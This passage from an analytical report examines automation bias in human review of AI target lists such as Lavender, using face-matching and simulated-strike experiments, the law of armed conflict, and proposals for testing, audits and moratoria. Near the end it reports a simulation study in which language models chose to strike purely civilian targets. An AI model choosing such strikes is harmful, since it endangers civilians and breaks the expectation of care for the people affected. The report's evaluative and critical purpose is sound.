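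The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm, a measure of automation bias, in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. The two groups rejected right advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 per cent for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public.

These percentages are hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues describe them as covering rounds in which the algorithm contradicted a person's first answer. But the totals, 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are about what one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice. If so, the denominator includes rounds with right advice, where nobody could have followed wrong advice. The paper's regression, which covers only rounds with wrong advice, gives 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The figures for rejecting right advice are probably much too high. If half the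 advice was right, a figure of 45 per cent of all rounds would mean that people rejected nine-tenths of the right advice, so the count seems to include people who kept a first answer that the algorithm had confirmed.

The gap between the groups on wrong advice looks real, but its cause is unclear. The researchers cautiously attribute it to military education and training with AI. But the cadets also got 77 per cent of their practice answers right, against 52 per cent for the public, so they may have needed the advice less. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. They couldn't adjust for the date, since the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and none of those who did was under fire or tired.

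### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to the public sample of 9,000 adults. They expected a little knowledge of AI to be worse than none. To test this, they combined quiz scores, familiarity with AI and experience of using it into one index. People with the lowest index scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest.

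Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as distrust among beginners, too much trust among people who know a little, and better judgement among people who know a lot. But a changed answer could be a correction or a new mistake, so the curve measures how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them. There is also little data at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 people got both quiz questions right. In the West Point study, which did look at wrong advice separately, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed it. So there isn't much evidence that a course on how AI works would make someone a better reviewer.

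Skill at the task had a clearer effect. People who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers on the AI's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people who got every round right. Harder pictures also made people more likely to change their answers.

### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

In the easier aircraft rounds, people could check the advice against the picture. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 students who could not. They saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The student said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's advice, answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Before the task, the researchers showed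 the students pictures of children and of damage from a drone strike so that they would take the decisions seriously.

The robot had not analysed the photographs. It agreed with the student half the time, whether or not the student was right. When it disagreed, students reversed their first answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed their answer in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Participants changed their decisions to fire or withdraw about as often as their identifications.

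It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. A plain device that gave its opinion in a text box changed people's minds almost as often as a humanoid that talked and gestured (65.1 against 67.9 per cent). People were somewhat harder to sway when they had initially judged someone to be a civilian than when they had initially judged someone to be an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people may resist bad advice to harm somebody more than bad advice to hold back.

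Deferring to the robot could have been reasonable given what the participants believed. Suppose a student is right 72 per cent of the time and thinks the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. On the student's beliefs, the robot alone is right with probability 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224 and the student alone with probability 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144, so the student should switch, which gives a 61 per cent chance of being right. The mistake was believing that the robot was right 80 per cent of the time. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and nobody ever told them which answers had been correct. An analyst who approves names for a target list and never learns which of them were wrong has the same problem.

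The size of the effect probably doesn't transfer to real targeting. The task tested memory of a symbol, and the researchers did not intend it to resemble how armed forces identify targets. The experiment shows how far people will defer to a machine when they are unsure, can't look again and have no record of its performance.

### Checking false matches from face recognition

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, collected pairs of photographs showing two different people whom a commercial face recognition algorithm would accept as the same person. They took pairs from four such algorithms and showed them to 801 untrained volunteers. Each volunteer judged nine of these pairs and three true matches, with no time limit and without seeing the algorithm's verdict.

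An agency that uses such an algorithm has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A loose setting might accept one in 1,000 comparisons between different people, and a strict one might accept one in 100,000. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches that only a loose setting would let through, but 21 per cent of those that would also pass a strict one. A strict setting removes the pairs that merely look a bit alike, so the reviewer is left with near doubles. (The paper's discussion says the detection rate dropped by more than half. In fact the miss rate more than doubled, while detection fell from 91.5 to 79 per cent.)

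Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings carry a hidden risk in police work. The risk arises if an agency assumes that its reviewers catch false matches as reliably under a strict setting as under a loose one. But the strict setting still leaves far fewer errors. In a million comparisons between different people, the loose setting produces 1,000 false matches and the strict setting produces ten. If reviewers missed each kind of false match at the rates in the study, about 88 of the 1,000 would get past them, compared with about two of the ten.

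The choice of algorithm mattered too. Going by the paper's sensitivity scores, volunteers missed about 17 per cent of the hardest false matches from two of the algorithms, 24 per cent from another and 29 per cent from the fourth. All four were similarly accurate on their own, so buyers who compare only the algorithms' error rates would not notice this difference. But each algorithm contributed just three false matches at each level of difficulty, so one unusually similar pair of faces could account for much of it.

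The volunteers also accepted only 67 per cent of the true matches, if "I am not sure" counts as a rejection. The researchers had picked the least similar true matches. They also showed three times as many false matches as true ones, which may have encouraged people to answer "different".

### From faces to threats

The results for faces apply most directly when a reviewer is confirming someone's identity, such as checking whether a passenger is the person in a police database. They are weaker evidence about whether a reviewer can tell that a man is not a militant.

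People have brain areas specialised for faces, and two good photographs usually contain enough evidence to tell whether they show the same person, but a file of phone records may not contain the answer. The file on Adem, the phone repairer in the earlier example, did not show that someone else carried his spare phone. A catch rate of 79 to 91 per cent for false positives is therefore probably too optimistic for reviewers who see only the records that produced the score. They might do as well on errors visible in the file, such as a birth date that makes the supposed fighter nine years old.

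Strict settings should have the same effect on risk scores. Raising the threshold removes people who faintly resemble known militants but leaves civilians who resemble them closely, such as the journalist Ahmad Zaidan, who travelled like a courier. A reviewer who looks for the same signs as the software will also find those people suspicious. For faces, human and machine judgements overlap only partly, which gives reviewers a chance to catch what the machine missed. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of about 0.5 between people's ratings of how alike two photographs of the same person looked and an algorithm's scores. Nobody has published a comparable figure for intelligence files.

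### Rejecting sound advice

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. Both have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which three people died after a Patriot missile battery's automated systems failed to identify friendly aircraft. They attribute the accidents partly to operators being used to relying on the automatic settings. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result.

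The same person can reject a machine's correct verdicts and be misled by its wrong ones within a few minutes. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 Americans to judge 78 pairs of faces, first alone and then with a verdict from a simulated recognition system. The participants knew that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time, or on 72 of the 78 pairs. They scored 65.3 per cent alone and 78.9 per cent with help, so the average participant must have rejected at least ten of the system's 72 correct verdicts. Yet on the six pairs that the system got wrong, its advice made participants less accurate.

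Mueller and colleagues used a system that made no mistakes on their 160 pairs of faces. They told participants that it had been more than 99.9 per cent accurate on similar faces. Anyone who copied its answers would have scored perfectly, but none of the 110 people in the two experiments did.

A high rejection rate is poor evidence that reviewers are catching errors, because they may be rejecting correct names and approving wrong ones. The only way to know is to compare their decisions with the correct answers.

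Some apparent automation bias may come from seeing any prior opinion, whether a machine's or a person's. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed 376 volunteers pairs of faces with a label saying whether they matched. The labels swayed the volunteers' judgements equally whether the supposed source was a computer or another person. Having a junior analyst confirm each machine label before passing it to a senior analyst would therefore not solve the problem, since the junior analyst's opinion would sway the senior one too.

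People seem more suspicious when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and others said they would use the system for information but not for advice. These self-reports don't show how the same people would treat a label like "member, 87 out of 100", which looks like information but carries a judgement about whom to attack.

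### Time and effort

Hua and colleagues removed each pair of faces from the screen after two, five or ten seconds. Before seeing the system's verdict, people did worse when they had less time. After seeing it, they changed their answers in 17.7 per cent of cases at two seconds and 14.8 per cent at ten. On the pairs that the system got wrong, accuracy after the advice fell by 44 per cent of its initial level at two seconds and by 31 per cent at ten. This suggests that having less time makes people more likely to accept errors, but there were only two such pairs at each time limit and the difference was not statistically significant. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

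These experiments don't settle whether more time would help people who review target lists. None gave participants an hour, a telephone and permission to make enquiries, which is the kind of time that would have helped Adem. They can't show that a longer look at the same file would help much. They also don't support the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza, since a file on a person's life takes longer to read than a pair of photographs takes to compare.

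The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. Many review systems probably make it harder to reject a name than to accept one, for example by letting reviewers accept it with one click but requiring written reasons to remove it.

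### Training and what the reviewer sees

Software's mistakes can mislead professionals too. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a meta-analysis of medical studies in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 per cent. But many of the most alarming experiments used people with no stake in the work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without bias all used experts doing tasks from their own field, and the bias was much weaker in those of the other nine that did the same. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Holbrook's large online sample may have had some of the same weakness, although the researchers excluded people who admitted not taking the task seriously.

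Experience does not reliably make people better at matching faces. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which specialist facial examiners were better than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces, but passport officers were not. In a German study, passport officers did better than novices, but those who had been in the job longer did worse. This may be because officers rarely find out when they have let an impostor through. Analysts who designate people as militants get even less feedback, particularly when the person they designated is dead.

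The form of the advice also matters. Mueller and colleagues gave one group the system's similarity score and another only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch". Both groups became more accurate by about the same amount, but the group that saw only verdicts became more inclined to say "match" and more confident even about pairs that were difficult for the system. A score would let a reviewer see which names barely crossed the threshold.

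Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's answer, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in the aircraft, drone and time-pressure experiments all answered before seeing any advice, and many still abandoned correct answers. A reviewer who opens a file already labelled "militant" has no earlier opinion to defend, so the label may influence reviewers more than these experiments suggest.

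### When mistakes are rare

Reviewers get worse at spotting errors as the errors become less common. In research that Mueller and colleagues cite, people who compared faces missed 25 per cent of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth were. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

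This is a problem for anyone who defends a target list as accurate and checked by people. If one name in ten on Lavender's list was wrong, as the army's sample suggested, mistakes were as rare as in the harder version of the face test. An analyst who has just approved 30 correct names in a row will expect the next one to be correct too. By contrast, the German officials who check the software's alerts about airline passengers discard more than half of them, so they have good reason to keep looking for mistakes.

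### How many errors remain after review

If F names on a list are wrong and reviewers catch a share r of them, F × (1 − r) wrong names remain. The table applies this to two invented lists of 10,000 names, assuming for now that reviewers never reject a correct name.

| Share of false positives caught | Wrong names left, if 1,000 were wrong | Share of the remaining list | Wrong names left, if 7,000 were wrong | Share of the remaining list |
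| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 10% | 7,000 | 70% |
| 20% | 800 | 8% | 5,600 | 65% |
| 50% | 500 | 5% | 3,500 | 54% |
| 79% | 210 | 2% | 1,470 | 33% |

The bottom row uses the catch rate for the hardest false matches in the study by Edakoth and colleagues. Even at that rate, a third of the names left on the worse list are wrong. Based on the research on rare mismatches, reviewers would catch roughly half the errors on the better list, which would leave 500 innocent people on it.

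Real reviewers also reject correct names. Suppose they reject 33 per cent of them, as the volunteers in the face study did with true matches. On the better list, reviewers who caught 79 per cent of the errors would remove 790 wrong names and 2,970 correct ones. Nearly four in five of their rejections would be mistakes, and a commander who learned this might blame the reviewers. On the worse list, the same reviewers would remove 5,530 wrong names and 990 correct ones, so they would appear much more accurate.

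Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might hope, because the first has already caught the errors that are easy to spot. If the second caught 30 per cent of the 210 errors that the first missed, 147 would remain, compared with 44 if the second independently caught 79 per cent.

### Would people do better alone?

Defenders of these systems argue that critics compare them with an imaginary, perfect human. The Israeli officer known as B. argued similarly when he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. The point is fair, because a 10 per cent error rate would be an improvement if analysts working without software were wrong 20 per cent of the time.

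The face experiments mostly support the defenders. In the study by Hua and colleagues, people scored 65.3 per cent alone and 78.9 per cent with the system, but the system alone scored 92.3 per cent, so accuracy would have been higher without the reviewer. The study also cites earlier work in which statistically combining separate judgements by people and algorithms did better than either alone. That method requires people to judge without seeing the machine's answer, and armies and police forces rarely describe their reviews that way.

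Criminal courts are a less favourable comparison, and arguably a closer one, since a judge setting bail must infer from records what a person might do. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which a judge saw a computer's risk assessment in only some cases. The assessment did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, would have made them less accurate. Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews the wider research on such tools and concludes that they have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

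These results are compatible because the face recognition system was far better than untrained people at a task with clear answers, while the bail score was not better than a judge. It is unknown which of the two a threat designation system resembles, because no army or intelligence agency has published a test of analysts assessing the same people with and without the software. Such a test would also need reliable knowledge of who those people were, which is often missing.

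Software also changes how many people an agency designates, so comparing error rates would not settle the argument either. If analysts working alone name 1,000 people and are wrong about 20 per cent of them, they list 200 innocent people. At half that error rate, a list as long as Lavender's, with 37,000 names, would include 3,700 innocent people.

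## Rules and proposals for military target lists

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks, but no treaty sets what share of the names on a target list may be wrong. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, confirms in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) that the law covers the use of AI in war. Commanders keep these duties when a program suggests the target, but lawyers disagree about what the duties require of an officer looking at a list of scores.

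### Duties before an attack

The fullest written version of the rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept the basic duties as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

The rule of distinction allows an army to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attacker in doubt about whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. The rule of proportionality also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

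If an army bombs a militant's flat and kills the family next door, lawyers will ask whether those deaths were excessive. If it bombs Adem, the phone repairer in the earlier example, because a program wrongly labelled him a militant, he is the object of the attack and no military advantage can justify killing him. The officers may still have acted lawfully if they reasonably believed the label after taking every feasible step to check it. An army therefore has to show that it did what it could to find names listed by mistake, and can't defend a 10 per cent error rate as acceptable collateral damage.

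The treaty does not define how much doubt protects a person. When ratifying it in 1998, Britain declared that the rule applied only to substantial doubt that remained after the available information had been assessed. The US Law of War Manual, as updated in July 2023, tells commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets. Neither the declaration nor the manual gives a percentage. An army could hardly ever attack a fighter out of uniform if any chance of error counted as doubt. But if it only had to be more than 50% sure that each person was a lawful target, almost half the people it deliberately attacked could be civilians.

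Suppose an officer has ten files, and a well-tested score gives each a 90 per cent chance of describing a militant. The officer should expect one of the ten people to be a civilian but doesn't know which. He could argue that each file leaves only slight doubt, but that argument is much weaker if a few more enquiries could have identified the civilian.

### What a likeness score leaves out

Whether someone is a lawful target depends on what he does for an armed group and whether he still does it, not on how closely his data resemble those of its members. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, members of a non-state armed group may be targeted at all times only if their continuing role is to fight, or to plan or command the fighting. The United States takes a broader view that covers anyone who belongs to the group, formally or in practice. The table applies both views to six people a program might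 flag.

| Person | ICRC guidance | Broader view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member of a rocket crew | Lawful target | Lawful target |
| Full-time bookkeeper of the armed wing | Civilian | Lawful target |
| Clerk in a ministry run by the political wing | Civilian | Civilian |
| Man who left the group two years ago | Civilian | Civilian |
| Fighter too badly wounded to resist | Protected from attack | Protected from attack |
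| Adem | Civilian | Civilian |

All six could have similar scores, because the bookkeeper telephones commanders every week, the former member still has friends in the group, and the wounded fighter's old records still look incriminating. The program can't determine which of these roles makes a person targetable, so its developers decide this, perhaps without noticing, when they choose the training cases. If they include civil defence workers among the known militants, as one source said Lavender's developers did, they make a legal error before the program scores anyone.

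In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that armies use associations and patterns of behaviour to treat more people and objects as targetable, which produces more targets but not necessarily more accurate targeting. The legal definition of a target has not changed, but a commander who wants more names has a reason to accept a weaker connection to the enemy.

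### The case that Lavender's use broke the law systematically

Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. They discussed it with the German news site netzpolitik.org in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). They argue that using such software leads to systematic violations of international law.

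According to Rehak, Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning to score each person's statistical likeness to a few confirmed militants. Resembling a militant does not make someone a lawful target, however the resemblance is measured.

The next step is to set a threshold, and in Woodcock's description, everyone who scores above it becomes a target for attack. No threshold separates militants from civilians perfectly, so whoever sets it can foresee that some civilians will score above it. The harm is pre-programmed in the sense that those civilians' deaths are a predictable result of where the threshold is set.

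Foreseeing mistakes isn't enough to prove a breach, however. Every army knows that some of its attacks will hit people it has misidentified, and the law does not forbid all attacks for that reason. The argument also has to show that officers skipped checks they could have made between the system's scoring of a target and the bombing. If they spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male, as the officer B. described, then they did skip such checks for the targets they handled this way. B. and others said their superiors had approved the procedure, so it would be fair to call the omissions "systematic".

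The Israeli military's account contradicts this premise. In an official statement cited by *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), it said that analysts verify whether each target meets the criteria of international law and its own directives. If they did so with independent evidence, the threshold determined only whom analysts reviewed. Woodcock and Rehak's conclusion therefore depends on the disputed testimony about review. That testimony is credible for some units early in the war, but it does not establish how the whole army used the list, or that nobody could use such a program lawfully.

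A separate accusation is that a list can be so inaccurate that attacking the people on it is indiscriminate. RUSI warns that a low threshold could lead to an effectively indiscriminate campaign, and Wolf thinks an extremely high error rate could do the same if reviewers do not correct the errors, but neither gives a number. An error rate of 10 per cent would probably not make attacks indiscriminate by itself, but an army can breach the duty to verify at any error rate if it skips a feasible check.

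### How much checking is feasible

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, from deciding which group members are lawful targets to confirming that the man in the house is the man on the list. In 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building. If the duty covered only the choice of target, an army that had chosen its target carefully could bomb the wrong place through carelessness without breaking the law. Likewise, confirming that a phone is in Adem's flat does not make up for a bad reason to look for him.

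States and lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf interprets this to mean that an army must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the burden on the military, which could be a delay, extra staff or a militant who escapes. Measuring the error rate is then itself a precaution, because without it nobody can estimate what another check would achieve. On a list of 10,000 names, halving an error rate of 20 per cent spares 1,000 people, while halving a rate of 1 per cent spares 50. The law might therefore require the same check in the first case but not in the second.

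The reported figures for Lavender allow a rough version of this comparison. Reviewing each of the 37,000 names for an hour would have taken 37,000 hours. If 3,700 of the names were wrong and reviewers caught half of them, they would have spared 1,850 people, or one for every 20 hours of work, not counting relatives who might have died in the same houses. If they caught only a tenth, they would have spared one person for every 100 hours. That is hard to call impracticable unless the delay would have let people on the list carry out serious attacks. Delay could be dangerous when the target was the commander of a rocket crew, but much less so when he was a junior member whom the army thought hardly worth an analyst's time.

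Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that an army cannot use lack of time as an excuse if it chose a method that leaves little time for checks. Wolf's comparison does not clearly rule out this excuse, since he counts processing fewer targets as a military disadvantage. Human Rights Watch has the better argument where the attacker sets the pace, because otherwise an army could weaken its duty to check names by buying software that produces them faster. The argument doesn't apply when the time pressure comes from an enemy who is about to fire.

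### Numbers in place of judgement

Dorsey's main objection would remain even if the error rate were low. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that decision-support systems turn complex judgements into thresholds and predictions, which steers commanders towards the machine's choices. They reason that the law requires a commander to judge a particular situation, but the software replaces much of that situation with a number, and people under pressure tend to defer to the number. A person may then approve the attack without having made the judgement the law requires.

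The experiments on reviewers support the claim about deference, at least when people are unsure and can't check the advice. The objection to using numbers at all is less convincing. An officer who reads that three in ten people with this profile are civilians might hesitate more than one who reads the word "member". Numbers do more harm when people use them to settle a question that has no numerical answer. A program can estimate how many people are in a building, but it can't calculate how many of their deaths would be justified to kill a junior militant. An army that sets a standing limit of 15 civilians for each junior target answers that question before anyone knows who the target is or who lives with him.

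Automated target designation also affects who answers for a mistake. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) reports warnings from human rights organisations that such systems make targeting routine for officers and weaken responsibility for violations. Commanders remain legally responsible, and Dorsey and Moffett write in their Lieber Institute article that mistakes made in reliance on AI could amount to war crimes. A conviction would be difficult, because prosecutors generally have to prove something worse than an honest mistake. A junior officer could say that his superiors had told him the program was 90 per cent accurate, but superiors who had decided that nobody needed to check for errors would have a weaker defence.

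### The case for using such tools

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, points out in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that an analyst could do the same work as these systems by hand, though usually more slowly and less thoroughly. If an analyst may lawfully infer from a man's calls, addresses and contacts that he belongs to an armed group, it is hard to see why the law would forbid a program from making the same inference. The rules apply to the decision to attack, which a person still has to make.

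Software could also improve verification. RUSI accepts that machine learning could in theory let analysts decide much more accurately, by combining many intelligence reports on one person. A program could look for reasons to take someone off a list as well as to put him on it. In Adem's case, it might detect that his spare phone is at his brother-in-law's address every night while his own phone is at home. An analyst with hundreds of files could easily miss that.

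If such a tool worked, commanders might have a duty to use it. Shoker and Dorsey, critics of current practice, argue that technology that makes extra precautions feasible can raise the standard by which lawyers judge an attack. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) accept that AI could improve humanitarian outcomes if armies constrain it properly. These systems are easiest to defend when a commander treats the list only as a set of leads, has analysts confirm each name with evidence the program did not use, and has the program search for contrary evidence too. Such a commander might well protect civilians better than one without the software.

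No army has published evidence that it has achieved this. Shoker and Dorsey call the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties poor and contested. They contrast claims of precision with the nearly 1,700 civilian deaths that Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted in the first 40 days of the war in Iran. That count doesn't show that AI increased civilian deaths, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died if officers had planned the same campaign without it.

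### Weapons reviews and the US directive

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law in some or all circumstances. An army that relies on a program to choose whom to attack has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, even if the program only recommends names and is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. Assaad and Dorsey think legal reviews should include such software. They also think the duty to conduct these reviews binds states outside the treaty, which is disputed.

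Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender could in principle have passed a legal review. A reviewer who read a description in which analysts verified every name might have found nothing unlawful, since the trouble reportedly came from how the army used the list. Software also changes after approval. The US military's Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later adapted it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a change calls for a new review.

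A review would be more useful if it approved a particular use of a program. The reviewer could allow its use in one region, only for people who score above a stated threshold, and only with independent evidence for each name. An officer who wanted to lower the threshold on a day with few targets would then need new approval. If the reviewer had the power to refuse, this could prevent the errors that come from quotas and from using a program in a place it was not built for.

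The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. If a program proposes a person as a target and an officer orders the strike, the officer has selected the target, so the program is not an autonomous weapon under the directive. The directive also covers some weapons that attack only what an operator has selected, but its rules concern the weapon, not the reliability of the list the operator used. The ordinary law of attack still applies to the officer.

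### Talks at the United Nations

Two UN processes deal with military AI. The broader one comes from General Assembly resolution 80/58 of December 2025, which concerns AI in the military domain as a whole and so clearly covers target lists. Under the resolution, governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups met for informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, but they did not negotiate rules. In a submission under an earlier resolution, the ICRC had advised states to start from existing law and identify where they needed further measures.

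Human Rights Watch focused its briefing for the June meetings on software that helps choose targets and left autonomous weapons to other negotiations. It called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Before lifting it, states would have to ensure meaningful human control, make the systems reliable and explainable, and stop using unreliable data or data gathered in breach of human rights. The organisation also wants states to disclose how they use AI in attacks, agree on good practice for testing and audits, and give victims a way to seek redress.

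The second process concerns autonomous weapons. Governments discussed them for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In November 2026 they decided to start drafting rules. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

Lavender would probably be outside those rules. Even Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, describes it as a data processing system, not an autonomous weapon, because a person separately decides on and carries out the attack. The negotiators could still affect target lists by specifying how much a person must know and do before an approval counts as human control. Without such a definition, an army could avoid the rules by adding an officer who approves every name in a few seconds.

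### Testing before use

Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and that an attacker who cannot foresee how a system will behave lacks the information that the law requires. The most useful test of a target list is to have investigators check a random sample of the names against their own evidence. An army could require, for example, that no more than 5 per cent of the names be wrong. If investigators checked 300 names, the army would have to reject the list if they found more than eight errors, so that a list with an error rate of 5 per cent or more would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. Lavender's reported error rate of 10 per cent would produce about 30 errors in a sample of that size, far more than the limit of eight.

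The limit of 5 per cent in this example is arbitrary, and officers would still have to check each name if the system passed the test. A limit is useful because someone has to choose and defend it before the attacks begin. The test would expose weak proxies and a threshold that is too low, but not a loose definition of membership. The army would have to repeat it after every change of threshold. Human Rights Watch also warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

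Current tests of language models can reveal whether a model attacks places it should know are civilian, but not whether it would wrongly label a civilian a militant. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put three models through simulated conflicts of 14 turns and counted how often they chose to strike purely civilian targets. The average per simulation was 3.47 strikes for LLaMA-3.1, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5, with wide margins of error. Newer models have since replaced all three.

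Shoker and Dorsey want armies to test the whole arrangement, including the data, the screen, the officers and the pace of work. One way would be to put names that investigators know to be wrong into the reviewers' ordinary queue, with safeguards so that nobody could act on them. Airports do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto baggage scanners' screens. If reviewers rejected 40 of 200 planted names, the army would know that they caught about 20 per cent of such errors. It could then give reviewers more time or better evidence and see whether the percentage rose. Of all the proposals, this would deal most directly with nominal review.

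The number of names matters as well as the quality of each check. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, warns that attacks accelerated by AI are outstripping human oversight. Human Rights Watch wants the speed and scale of these systems to stay within their users' mental capacities. An army could do this by capping the number of names each officer approves in a day. If a proper check takes an hour, an officer who works a 12-hour day should approve at most 12 names, and the army would have to find more officers or accept a shorter list. A cap would do little good if officers spent the hour rereading the records that produced the score.

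### Independent audit

Audits can find errors that no test before use would reveal. An auditor could reopen a sample of past cases and compare each person's label with what investigators learned about his real role after the attack. For this, the army would have to record the score, the threshold, the program version, the evidence the reviewer saw and the time he spent on it. These records would show whether officers had lowered the threshold to fill a quota or widened the definition of a member. They would also stop the army from counting everyone it killed as a confirmed militant and training the next version on those cases.

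The main weakness of an audit is that it comes after the first people have died. It also needs staff independent of the commanders they examine. The United States has been cutting the offices best placed to help. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. The Defense Department says an AI assistant cut the time to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that nobody has independently verified this, and that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate. A test of accuracy would have to count the civilian sites the assistant missed.

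Armies will resist outside auditors because the files reveal secret sources. An inspector with a security clearance could read the files and publish only the error rates, the number of cases examined and the method. That would be more than any army has disclosed so far.

### A moratorium

A moratorium would prevent more of the software's errors than testing or audits, because nobody would attack a person on the basis of the software's output. The effect on civilians would depend on what replaced the software. If analysts chose as many targets by hand and made more mistakes, more civilians could die. But a slower process would probably produce a much shorter list, which might save more people than any change in the error rate.

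The wording of a ban would also matter, because a government could say that AI was only one of several sources and so never the "basis" for an attack. States could adopt a narrower ban that would be easier to apply, forbidding attacks on anyone whose label rests only on a score and the records behind it, and requiring at least one independent piece of evidence about what the person does. Such a rule might have saved Adem, and it would still let armies use software to find leads or look for signs that a target is a civilian.

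A ban on unreliable data should reduce false positives. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Banning data that an army gathered unlawfully would protect people's privacy, but its effect on accuracy is less certain because those records can sometimes clear an innocent person.

### Limits set by suppliers

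Companies that supply armies can refuse some uses of their products. In February 2026, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department became public. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military carries out. When Anthropic refused to drop the bans, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

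Neither limit would protect someone like Adem, because he is not American and an officer would approve his name. Shoker and Dorsey call such red lines a remarkably low bar, because they concern extreme cases and leave out the software that already helps select targets. Human Rights Watch cites reports that US forces used Claude within the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran during the campaign that began on 28 February.

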